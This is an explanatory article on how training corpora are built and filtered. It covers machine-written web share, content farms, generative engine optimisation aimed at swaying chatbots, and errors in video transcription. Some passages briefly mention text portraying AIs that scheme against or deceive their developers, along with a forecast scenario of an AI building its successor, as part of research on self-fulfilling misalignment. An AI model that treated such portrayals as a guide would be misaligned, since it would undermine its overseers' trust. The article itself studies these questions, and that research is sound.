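# Filtering low-quality speculation about AI and video transcripts out of language model training data

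## What training corpora contain and what a filter is asked to remove

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. It learns from a training corpus, a collection of documents that runs to trillions of words, most of them from web pages. Training-data filtering determines which of those documents the model is trained on. The usual targets are spam, pornography and pages of stray code. Since chatbots became common, text written by language models and text that speculates about what AI is or will do have also become candidates for removal. Both reach a corpus as articles and video transcripts.

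### From crawl to corpus

Most openly documented corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. The crawler reaches only pages that anyone can read without paying or logging in, so paywalled sites are probably under-represented, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Content farms, which are sites or channels that publish cheap material in bulk to earn advertising or search traffic, have no reason to require payment or a login.

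Each page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, with menus, cookie notices and advertisements around the text. Extraction software removes most of that, but Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) point out in *FinerWeb-10BT* that many documents in RefinedWeb, a widely used corpus, still had stray lines after this step.

Few developers of leading models show what happens next, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, and reported in *Olmo 3* how many web documents remained at each step.

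| Step | Web documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Simple rules make the largest cut. They remove pages from a list of spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repetition, pages with common spam phrases, and every page that is not in English. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran an English filter alone over a sample of Common Crawl, and 28% of the text remained. Rules like these measure a page's form, which is only loosely related to its quality. For example, FineWeb, another large corpus, drops any document in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters,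 which removes menus but would also remove a good deal of poetry.

Software then computes a short fingerprint of each document and deletes exact copies, which made up two thirds of what the rules had let through. A looser comparison finds pages that differ only in a header or footer, and a last pass cuts long passages that recur across documents. If a content farm thoroughly rewords an article a hundred times, all hundred versions would probably remain.

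Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents with two small classifiers, one for topic and one for quality. A quality classifier scores each document by its resemblance to a chosen set of good documents. The 24 topics and 20 quality bands gave them 480 bins, and they could decide how much text to draw from each. In one of their examples, they discard the bottom 40% of the text and repeat the top 5% seven times. Practitioners use the term upsampling for adding or repeating documents of one kind to increase their share of the training data. So they often decide how much weight to give a document, not just whether to keep it. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Web pages supply 76% of it, and most of the rest is academic PDFs and computer code.

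*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens. The snapshots run up to October 2025, and the last filter was a pair of fine-tuned language models. Heavy filtering keeps very little of the original crawl. Mohri and colleagues put the share at about 1% for DCLM-Baseline, a standard research corpus, and the Olmo 3 counts give a similar figure. Much of the discarded material is copies and foreign-language pages, so these figures don't mean that 99% of the web is bad.

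In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated. They labelled each page by topic and by format, and found the two labels nearly independent. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. Audio transcripts, a category that combines podcasts and film dialogue with lectures and court hearings, made up 2.5%. Spam and advertisements still made up 2.2% after the cleaning. None of the 24 topics is AI, and an article about chatbots could be filed under science, software, politics or entertainment, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much text about AI a corpus contains.

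### From corpus to assistant

Training then happens in stages, and a filter can act at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model starts with random parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict text across the whole corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is not yet suited to most practical uses. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

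Many developers now insert midtraining, a shorter stage on more selected text, between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the amount in pretraining, with a large share of mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A short stage on long documents followed before post-training.

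### Two reasons to filter

The older reason for filtering is to improve a model's knowledge. Computing time is limited, and training on cookie notices leaves less of it for chemistry. The model may also pick up false claims from bad pages. Mohri and colleagues question filtering, but they grant that picking the better part of the crawl is natural when a developer can train on only part of it.

A newer reason for filtering is the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. By the time post-training casts a base model as an AI assistant, the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how AIs supposedly act. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text ranges from science fiction to technical papers about systems that scheme against their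 developers. Tice and colleagues test the hypothesis by training models of the same design on different amounts of text about AIs behaving badly.

These reasons can lead to opposite decisions about the same page. A rigorous paper on how an AI system might deceive its overseers is excellent material for teaching a model facts, but someone worried about the model's expectations might want to remove it. A garbled recipe is poor material for teaching facts but would give that person no reason to remove it.

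### Three properties that come apart

People who call training data "junk" often conflate three properties: poor quality, machine authorship, and speculation about AI. A text is of poor quality if it is of little use to a reader because it is incoherent, padded, wrong, or hardly prose at all. It is machine-authored if a language model generated or substantially edited it, however good the result. It is speculative if it makes claims or predictions about AI with little or no evidence. Such speculation is one part of AI discourse, which is any text that describes AI systems or predicts how they behave.

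Some invented documents show how the properties separate.

| Document | Poor quality | Machine-written | Speculates about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A language model's careful manual for a dishwasher, correct in every step | No | Yes | No |
| A person's careless blog post predicting a robot revolt by spring | Yes | No | Yes |
| A researcher's serious forecast of AI risk, with its assumptions and odds | No | No | Arguable |
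| A synthetic video script about "sentient" chatbots, full of padding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A plumber's own web page that repeats the name of the town sixty times | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher's paper measuring how often chatbots get sums wrong | No | No | No |

A perfect detector of machine-written text would remove the manual and the video script but keep the robot revolt text. A perfect quality filter would keep the manual and remove the blog post, the video script and the plumber text. A blocklist removes any document that contains certain words or patterns. If it listed "AI", "robot" and "chatbot", it would remove four of the six documents, including the paper about sums, which contains no speculation.

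Researchers do not agree on how the properties relate. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that "high-quality" has no universal standard, and define it for their purposes as "human-written, continuous English text from the main content of a website". The dishwasher manual fails that test whatever its merits, and so does programming code, which they list as low quality. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately generated or collected synthetic text for the midtraining data of Olmo 3, where the sources they label synthetic add up to about 57% of the tokens. "Slop" is the popular word for bad AI text, but Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, observe that people can perceive human writing as slop, and that some machine-written text does not read that way.

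Machine authorship is a matter of degree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, including text that a model only revised. Pew Research Center used a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine) and counted every page that scored 0.2 or above.

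### Where the line falls

Speculation can turn out to be true, as some forecasts about 2035 will, though nobody can check them today. False text can also contain no speculation, such as a tidy, confident page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Mohri and colleagues give non-factual text that looks identical to high-quality text as an example of data that could do harm. A filter can't identify such text by its style.

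Speculation can also be worth keeping, since someone who asks an assistant about the arguments for AI risk would want its training data to have included some of them. *AI 2027*, a published scenario that Tice and colleagues used as source material for test questions, is a hard case. It describes how a future system called Agent-4 begins building its successor. It is a forecast written as a story, and readers disagree about how much evidence supports it. A filter that removes fiction about AI might remove it unless the filter makes an exception for serious forecasts.

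The people who build a filter decide what it removes, usually through a word list or a threshold that few people examine. Tice and colleagues built a blocklist that targets general AI discourse and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human entities, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Neither target depends on how much evidence a text offers. That suits their hypothesis, which is about how text portrays AIs, but it means their filter does not separate speculation from well-supported writing.

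Experts also disagree about which documents are slop. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors judge whether news articles and short answers were slop. Agreement between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers caution that this statistic can understate agreement when one label is uncommon, but an alternative that corrects for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. On the alternative measure, the editors' agreement reached 0.75 on whether a text had factual problems. The higher agreement on this narrower question is a decent argument for giving a filter a narrow target.

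### Counting a filter's errors

Once someone has defined which documents a filter should remove, two numbers describe how well it finds them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents should be removed, and the filter flags 150 documents, 90 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged documents that the filter rightly flagged: 90 / 150 = 60%.
- Recall is the share of target documents that it flagged: 90 / 100 = 90%.

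The filter has missed 10 targets and removed 60 documents it should have kept. Which error is worse depends on the reason for filtering. If the targets are spam, the 10 left in the corpus hardly affect what a model knows, but losing the 60 other documents may. If the targets are text about hostile AIs, and a small amount of it were enough to shape a model's behaviour, the 10 missed documents would be the bigger worry.

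Precision also depends on how common the targets are. The filter above wrongly flags 60 of 900 non-target documents, or one in fifteen. In a collection of 1,000 documents with only 10 targets, it would catch 9 targets and wrongly flag 66 other documents, for a precision of 9 / 75, or 12%. On a test set that is half targets, its precision would be about 93%. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag up to about 650 million of the 9.7 billion web documents behind Olmo 3.

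## How content-farm pages enter web crawls

The cheaply made pages that a filter should remove are becoming more common on the web because they earn money. A crawler collects them along with everything else it can reach.

### How a cheap page earns money

A content farm's simplest source of income is advertising. When someone opens a page, its code sends a request to an advertising exchange, an advertiser fills the slot, and the publisher receives a small payment. Each view pays so little that profit depends on publishing many pages at very low cost. According to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, companies turned to language models as an alternative to paying people hundreds of dollars for content.

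DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising, counts the requests that come from "AI slop" pages. The monthly count rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, as Flynn and Fischer reported in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (2026). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, and traffic to them had quadrupled. Some of this rise could come from DoubleVerify getting better at spotting the pages. The number of requests can also exceed the number of readers, since one visit can trigger several requests and automated visits trigger them too.

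In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) studied how the owners of machine-written sites make money. They compared about 10,000 sites where a language model wrote most of the prose with about 14,000 other sites. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. These incentives included advertisements, a service for sale, and affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys something. The machine-written sites more often used AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising service (16.9% against 12.1%), and less often used networks that admit only high-quality sites (3.7% against 6.3%). Only 3.1% had links for subscribing or donating, against 8.6% of the others. He and Govindan conclude that machine-written sites tend to make money from one-off visits rather than returning readers.

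The largest group of sites found sharing one AdSense account has 18 members. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and over 290,000 in all. Each article can attract visitors from a different search, which gives a site reason to publish far more on its subject than any one reader would want.

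Another group of 32 near-identical sites has no advertising. These sites publish generic articles on subjects like jewellery and science, with links to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to boost their search rankings. The operators are selling these links, which search engines treat as a sign of importance, and use the articles to make the pages look normal.

A newer motive is to influence chatbots, many of which search the web and draw on the pages they retrieve when they answer. A company that sells accounting software can publish dozens of pages that compare accounting products and favour its own, hoping a chatbot will retrieve a few of them when someone asks which product is best. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after search engine optimisation. Flynn and Fischer write that brands and publishers now compete to influence what chatbots recommend, and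 that this has worsened the incentive problems that search already had. Unlike an advertising page, which needs visitors to earn money, a page aimed at chatbots can work without any human visitors, so a lack of readers is no longer a reason to stop publishing. The page may also end up in a training corpus, where it could affect a model that never searches the web.

Many machine-written sites are not content farms. The largest category in He and Govindan's data was service businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, that had a language model write their pages (3,578 of 10,070 sites). Editorial and affiliate sites, the closest match to content farms, together made up 39%. Some of these showed no sign of making money, and He and Govindan think many are hobby projects, new launches or abandoned sites. Estimates of how much text is machine-written therefore do not measure how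 much comes from content farms, which existed long before language models.

### From publication to corpus

Some operators publish on old web addresses, which may still have incoming links and a good reputation. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing and found 2,470 machine-written sites in the results. Two thirds of these sites had at least one archived page from before 2023. About a third of those older addresses had been nearly empty or inactive for years. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

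Other sites stayed in use but changed how they produced their text. For 34,172 sites in the Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan had enough dated pages to compare text from before and after ChatGPT's launch. On 14% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test. One site on employee benefits kept the same author name and topics, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

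Switching to machine-written text also seems to increase a site's output. Among the sites from the Bing results with a steady record before ChatGPT, the median machine-written site gained new archived pages at 2.3 times its earlier rate, while the median for other sites fell to 0.7 times. This is a problem for filtering by domain, because a site that deserved its good reputation in 2015 may now publish very different material.

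Common Crawl has changed its crawling policy to combat link spam, as Visokay and colleagues note, but a site with ordinary links and readable articles still gets in. The rule-based filters applied next probably do little to stop it. He and Govindan used a relaxed version of one such rule set, from the Dolma training corpus, to select pages of proper prose before running their detector. Every site they labelled as machine-written had at least 15 pages that passed, because they didn't classify sites with fewer. The rules reject text with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points, and language models don't usually write like that. He and Govindan also discarded pages that mostly repeated others on the same site, so removing exact copies would not have caught the remaining pages either.

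### How much of the web is machine-written

A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Recent measurements range from 10% to 50%, and they mostly count different things.

Visokay and colleagues have the largest sample, with 5,118,347 pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with each incoming link, and more so when the linking domain scores highly. They then sampled six tiers separately to get enough pages from the few domains at the top. One detector scored every page and a second scored the English ones, and the researchers corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Their estimate for August 2026 is 24%, with a 95%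 interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. Of its pages, 11.6% contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The gap barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. Still, a lack of links is not a reliable sign of machine authorship. A developer who dropped the whole bottom tier would discard mostly human writing, since 72.5% of its pages contain no machine-written text by this estimate.

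Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and its detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so the 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages. Pew notes that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

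Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI text appears on new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled web addresses from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of pages over time, in 33 monthly batches from August 2022 to May 2025. For each address, they took the oldest stored copy and ran an AI-text detector on its longest paragraph if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

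Graphite estimated the share of new articles in which most of the text appeared to involve AI. It took 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, that its own classifier labelled as articles or listicles (articles in the form of a list), and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, and was still 49.9% a year later. Graphite sells marketing services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its raw classifications. An earlier version of the study, which used a single detector, gave figures about three percentage points higher.

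He and Govindan found that 7.3% of the 117,069 sites in their Common Crawl sample were mostly machine-written. They dated each site by its earliest archived page in the sample. The share rose from 2.0% of sites dated to late 2022 to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. Their inexpensive detector often misses text from newer language models, which they suspect explains the drop, so they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

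| Source | What it counts | Language | Corrected for detector errors? | Machine-written share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | All | Yes | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All pages, July 2026 | English | No | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | English | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived sites, mid-2025 | English | No | 35% |
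| Graphite | New articles and listicles, early 2026 | English | No | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first seen in early 2026 | English | No | 21% |

### Why the figures differ

The biggest difference between the estimates is that some cover all existing pages and others cover only new ones. A page from 2015 can stay in every crawl for a decade, and unless someone has edited it since, no language model wrote any of it. If 30% of the pages in a crawl were new and 35% of those were machine-written, 10.5% of the whole crawl would be machine-written, which is about what Pew found. Graphite's figure for new material is higher than the others, probably because it counts only articles and listicles, which are what content farms publish, and leaves out things like product pages and forums.

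Differences in language coverage do not explain the gap of more than 20 points between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues included all languages and Pew only English, but machine-written text is more common in English. Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. Pew should therefore have found the higher figure, but it found 10%. Both groups used the same open detector on Common Crawl snapshots about a month apart, so the gap needs another explanation.

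Part of it is the correction for detector errors. A detector flags some share of the machine-written pages (its recall) and wrongly flags some share of the human ones (its false-positive rate). If p is the true share of machine-written pages, then

flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

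Visokay and colleagues estimated both error rates. They counted flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives, because hardly any machine-written text was online then. They measured recall on test collections of text known to be machine-written, where the open detector caught about 72% of the fully machine-written English text. Their full model also lets the error rates vary with factors such as language and page length, but the simple formula is enough for a rough check on Pew's number. If 10% of pages are flagged, the false positive rate is about 1% (Pew's rate before ChatGPT) and recall is 72%, then p is about 13%.

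Page length probably matters too. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of all page captures, while Pew describes no minimum. If those short pages get almost no flags, 13% of all pages is about 22% of the longer ones. Pew also seems to have set a stricter threshold, since it flagged about 1% of English pages from before ChatGPT, whereas Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. A stricter threshold misses more machine-written text. If Pew's caught only half of it, the same arithmetic would give about 32%, almost exactly the figure from Visokay and colleagues. Nobody has measured recall at Pew's threshold on these pages, so this shows only that the two results can be compatible.

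Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, and it suggests that publishers lost interest because such articles do badly in search. Visokay and colleagues, however, found that the machine-written share of the whole web has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. The overall share can keep rising while the share of new pages stays level, because new pages keep replacing old ones. But if the share of new pages stayed at 50% and pages turned over at a steady rate, the overall share should rise more slowly as it approached 50%. Something else must be adding machine-written text, which could be growth in pages that aren't articles, such as those of the service businesses in He and Govindan's data, owners rewriting old pages, or faster publishing in general.

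He and Govindan's results also cast some doubt on Graphite's explanation. At least one machine-written site appeared in the top ten Bing results for 43.8% of their how-to searches, and such sites ranked only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Graphite's claim is about Google and ChatGPT rather than Bing, so both could be right.

All of these studies measured crawls or archives, not finished training corpora, and the date of a crawl makes a large difference. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages contained machine-written text in January 2025. The snapshots behind Olmo 3 end in December 2024, and most of them predate ChatGPT, so the machine-written share of that collection was probably well below 11% before any filtering. A developer who relies on snapshots from 2026 starts with far more machine-written text. Dan Klein,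 a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises a concern about this in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. He argues that models are capable because they learned from writing that people produced without them, and asks what will supply new knowledge if people stop producing it.

### What the machine-written pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about what AI does to online writing. For each belief, they computed a measure for every monthly batch and checked whether it rose or fell with the batch's share of AI text. They counted a correlation as statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing one at least that strong by chance, was below 0.05.

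| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Tone becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Falsehoods become more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links to sources become rarer | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
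| Text becomes padded | How far software can compress it | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Writing styles converge | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The data supported only the first two. AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Their similarity score was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so two random machine-written pages still have little in common. The difference in tone was much larger, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 for the AI sites and 0.34 for the others.

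The result on falsehood is the most surprising, since 75% of the American adults surveyed believed that AI text was bringing them more false information, but it comes from one of the weaker tests. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence on them online. Each person checked five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily have missed a moderate rise in falsehoods. Claims that the checkers could neither confirm nor refute did not count as false. The test also compared months with one another, not machine-written pages with human ones, so it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The result is still some evidence against the idea that AI text has already filled the web with easily refuted claims, and a filter for machine-written text might not remove most false text.

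The result on style may reflect a crude measure based on three-character sequences. Pew Research Center counted habits of AI writing on pages from after ChatGPT's release. It found that em dashes are about twice as frequent as in 2023 and that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. A measure based on three-character sequences would barely detect these changes.

Dolezal and colleagues expect future models to learn from crawled text that is less varied in meaning. They don't regard AI text as bad in itself, and mention that it can help people who write in a second language or have limited literacy take part in online discussion.

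### How much of it is about AI

None of these studies sorted pages by whether they were about AI. Visokay and colleagues broke their results down by language, links, page length and type of domain, and Pew used type of domain. He and Govindan sorted sites by kind of business, so a content farm that publishes predictions about AI would be in the same category as the one that publishes egg recipes.

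The content-farm subjects that He and Govindan mention include home improvement, tyres, gemstones, pet birds and board-game rules, but they didn't choose these examples to represent the range of topics. Content farms write about whatever people search for, and people search for AI a lot, so some of the output must be about AI. A word search can find the documents in a corpus that mention AI, but it can't show which came from a content farm or which make claims without evidence. The share of content-farm output that speculates about AI is unknown.

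## How videos become training text

A language model that trains on text can't use a video until a person or program has transcribed its speech. Corpus builders either download existing captions or run speech recognition on the audio themselves. Crawlers also collect some transcripts from ordinary web pages.

### Captions and fresh transcription

YouTube uploaders can supply captions or let the site's speech recognition generate them. In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) gathered 86,400 hours of openly licensed video with uploaded captions and 335,845 hours with automatic ones.

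YouTube cuts automatic captions into pieces short enough for a screen, 33.5 characters on average and never more than 44. The sample Li and colleagues print has no capitals or full stops, and one line ends "you're spending your money" while the next begins "public money or somebody's money". A reader can work out the meaning with some effort. Uploaded captions are longer and more varied, but some only describe the scene, noting laughter or music while somebody is talking.

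Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of caption by training one speech recogniser on 100,000 English utterances with uploaded captions and another on 100,000 with automatic ones. They first discarded captions that matched the audio badly. The first recogniser had a character error rate of 14.9% and the second 32.3%. The second did worse because it left out 26.6% of characters, against 7.5% for the first, which suggests that automatic captions often skip speech. The videos date from July 2023 or earlier, and YouTube's captioning may have improved since.

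Transcribing the audio anew takes computing time, but it gives the developer punctuated text and control over the settings. The most popular open tool is Whisper, a free model from OpenAI that covers 99 languages. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large version, against 568,000 for the most downloaded open alternative.

### What developers have used

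*The Pile* (2021) describes an early public corpus that includes video captions among its 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. The research group EleutherAI released it for free in 2020. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, writes that the captions came from about 170,000 videos. These included videos from channels such as MIT, Harvard and the BBC, and from entertainers, with 337 by PewDiePie. According to heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training*, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Anthropic all used the corpus. Hardly any of the videos can have had a machine-written script, because the corpus was released two years before ChatGPT.

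heise online also recalls press reports from April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed a million hours of YouTube video to train ChatGPT. At 150 words a minute, that would be 9 billion words, or roughly 12 billion tokens. It sounds enormous, but it would be only about 0.2% of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's.

In the same year, the French company Pleias released YouTube-Commons. Makaryan, in *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training*, gives its size as over two million transcripts and nearly 30 billion words. The average transcript would then have about 15,000 words, or 100 minutes of speech, while the captioned videos in YODAS average between 9 and 14 minutes, so the word count may include translated captions.

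The best-documented recent case is the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used Whisper to transcribe 1.1 million YouTube videos, totaling more than 470,000 hours. Current practice at the leading companies is mostly undocumented. When heise online wrote its article, nobody outside Google knew whether the company trained its Gemini models on YouTube subtitles. YouTube's terms forbid automated access to its videos, which gives other companies a reason not to disclose whether they use them.

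### One video from script to corpus

404 Media describes a glut of AI-generated history videos made for people to fall asleep to. Most are over three hours long, with titles like "Unusual Medieval Cures for Common Illnesses". Such a video could become training text as follows.

The operator asks a language model for a script, which takes about 27,000 words for three hours of narration. If the script contains a made-up remedy, it may go unnoticed, because the operator has little reason to check it and much of the audience is asleep.

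Text-to-speech software then reads the script aloud, and the operator adds pictures, perhaps quiet music, and uploads the result. YouTube pays according to how many people watch and see the advertisements. One creator told MPR News (2025) that he spends an hour or two on each AI video and earned $9,000 from them in his best month. Some operators run many channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of 26 channels with near-identical videos and synchronised posting schedules.

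Next, a corpus builder collects the text. If the operator uploaded the script as captions, the corpus gets the language model's words unchanged, and they would count as "manual" captions in YODAS. Otherwise, the script has to be transcribed from the audio by speech recognition. This is probably easy with a synthetic narrator, since there is one clear voice and nobody interrupts. A recorded meeting is much harder because people talk over one another far from the microphone, so transcription may introduce fewer errors into a machine-written script than into real conversation.

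The transcript then goes through the corpus's filters. Kandpal and colleagues count two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words. If an operator posts the same audio on five channels, the transcripts should be identical and the filter should leave one. But if two synthetic voices read the same script and the transcripts differ at one word in a hundred, scattered at random, a run of 20 words has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of containing no difference. The transcripts then share about 82% of their 20-grams, which is below the threshold, so the corpus keeps both. In practice errors cluster on difficult words, which leaves more runs intact, but light rewording by the operator would have the same effect as scattered errors.

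The finished transcript has lost a good deal:

- Automatic captions drop punctuation, and a plain transcript of an interview doesn't show who is speaking.
- The pictures are gone. A lecturer's "as you can see here" now refers to nothing.
- Links to sources are in the video's description, outside the speech.
- YouTube's "altered content" label, which tells viewers that a video is synthetic, is also outside the speech. A corpus builder has to save it separately or lose it.

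Speech recognition adds errors, and the transcript keeps any sponsor's message that the narrator reads out. Extraction software can often recognise an advertisement on a web page by its place in the code, but in a transcript nothing marks the sponsor's message as separate from the rest of the narration.

### Errors and invented sentences

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Zolkepli measured 3.5% for Whisper's large-v3 version on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read English audiobooks. At that rate, the three-hour script would contain about 950 errors. On Malaysian speech, the rate was 31.8%.

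That ninefold gap is the closest thing to an accent comparison in these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accent. Malaysian speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence, and people talk differently when they aren't reading a book aloud. To isolate it, a researcher would need speakers with different accents to read the same sentences into similar microphones.

Whisper also produces sentences that nobody said. One part of the model encodes the audio, and another generates the text a piece at a time, much as a language model does. When the audio provides little information, the second part generates whatever text is likely. Researchers call this hallucination and measure it on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty.

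| Recording without speech | Clips | Clips on which Whisper large-v3 wrote words | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Sounds, noise and silence | 301,317 | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |

The last row comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025). Their figure is probably lower because they used different settings as well as different clips. They set Whisper's language to English and mostly kept its defaults, while Zolkepli forced no language and turned off one of Whisper's fallback checks.

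Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected. Others include a credit to the Amara subtitling community and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". Barański and colleagues attribute these to Whisper's training on video transcripts. A YouTuber's sign-off can therefore enter a corpus from a video with no speech. A developer can delete stock phrases with a word list, but this also removes some that speakers actually said. A hallucinated sentence that fits the video's subject is much harder to find.

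Most videos that a corpus builder would want are full of speech, so these rates are far higher than they would be for typical transcripts. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia. Speech recognition can therefore invent words for some groups more often than for others.

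How the audio is prepared makes a large difference to the transcript. Zolkepli checked several collections for invented text and runaway repetition, and found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips with heavy background noise. The rate was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but whose makers had cut the recordings down to speech. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds to 10-second recordings in a way they knew would trigger errors in Whisper. The word error rate reached 104.8% (it can exceed 100% because added words count as errors). It fell to 8.0% when they first removed the stretches without speech using SileroVAD, and to 6.5% when they also deleted repetitions and known stock phrases.

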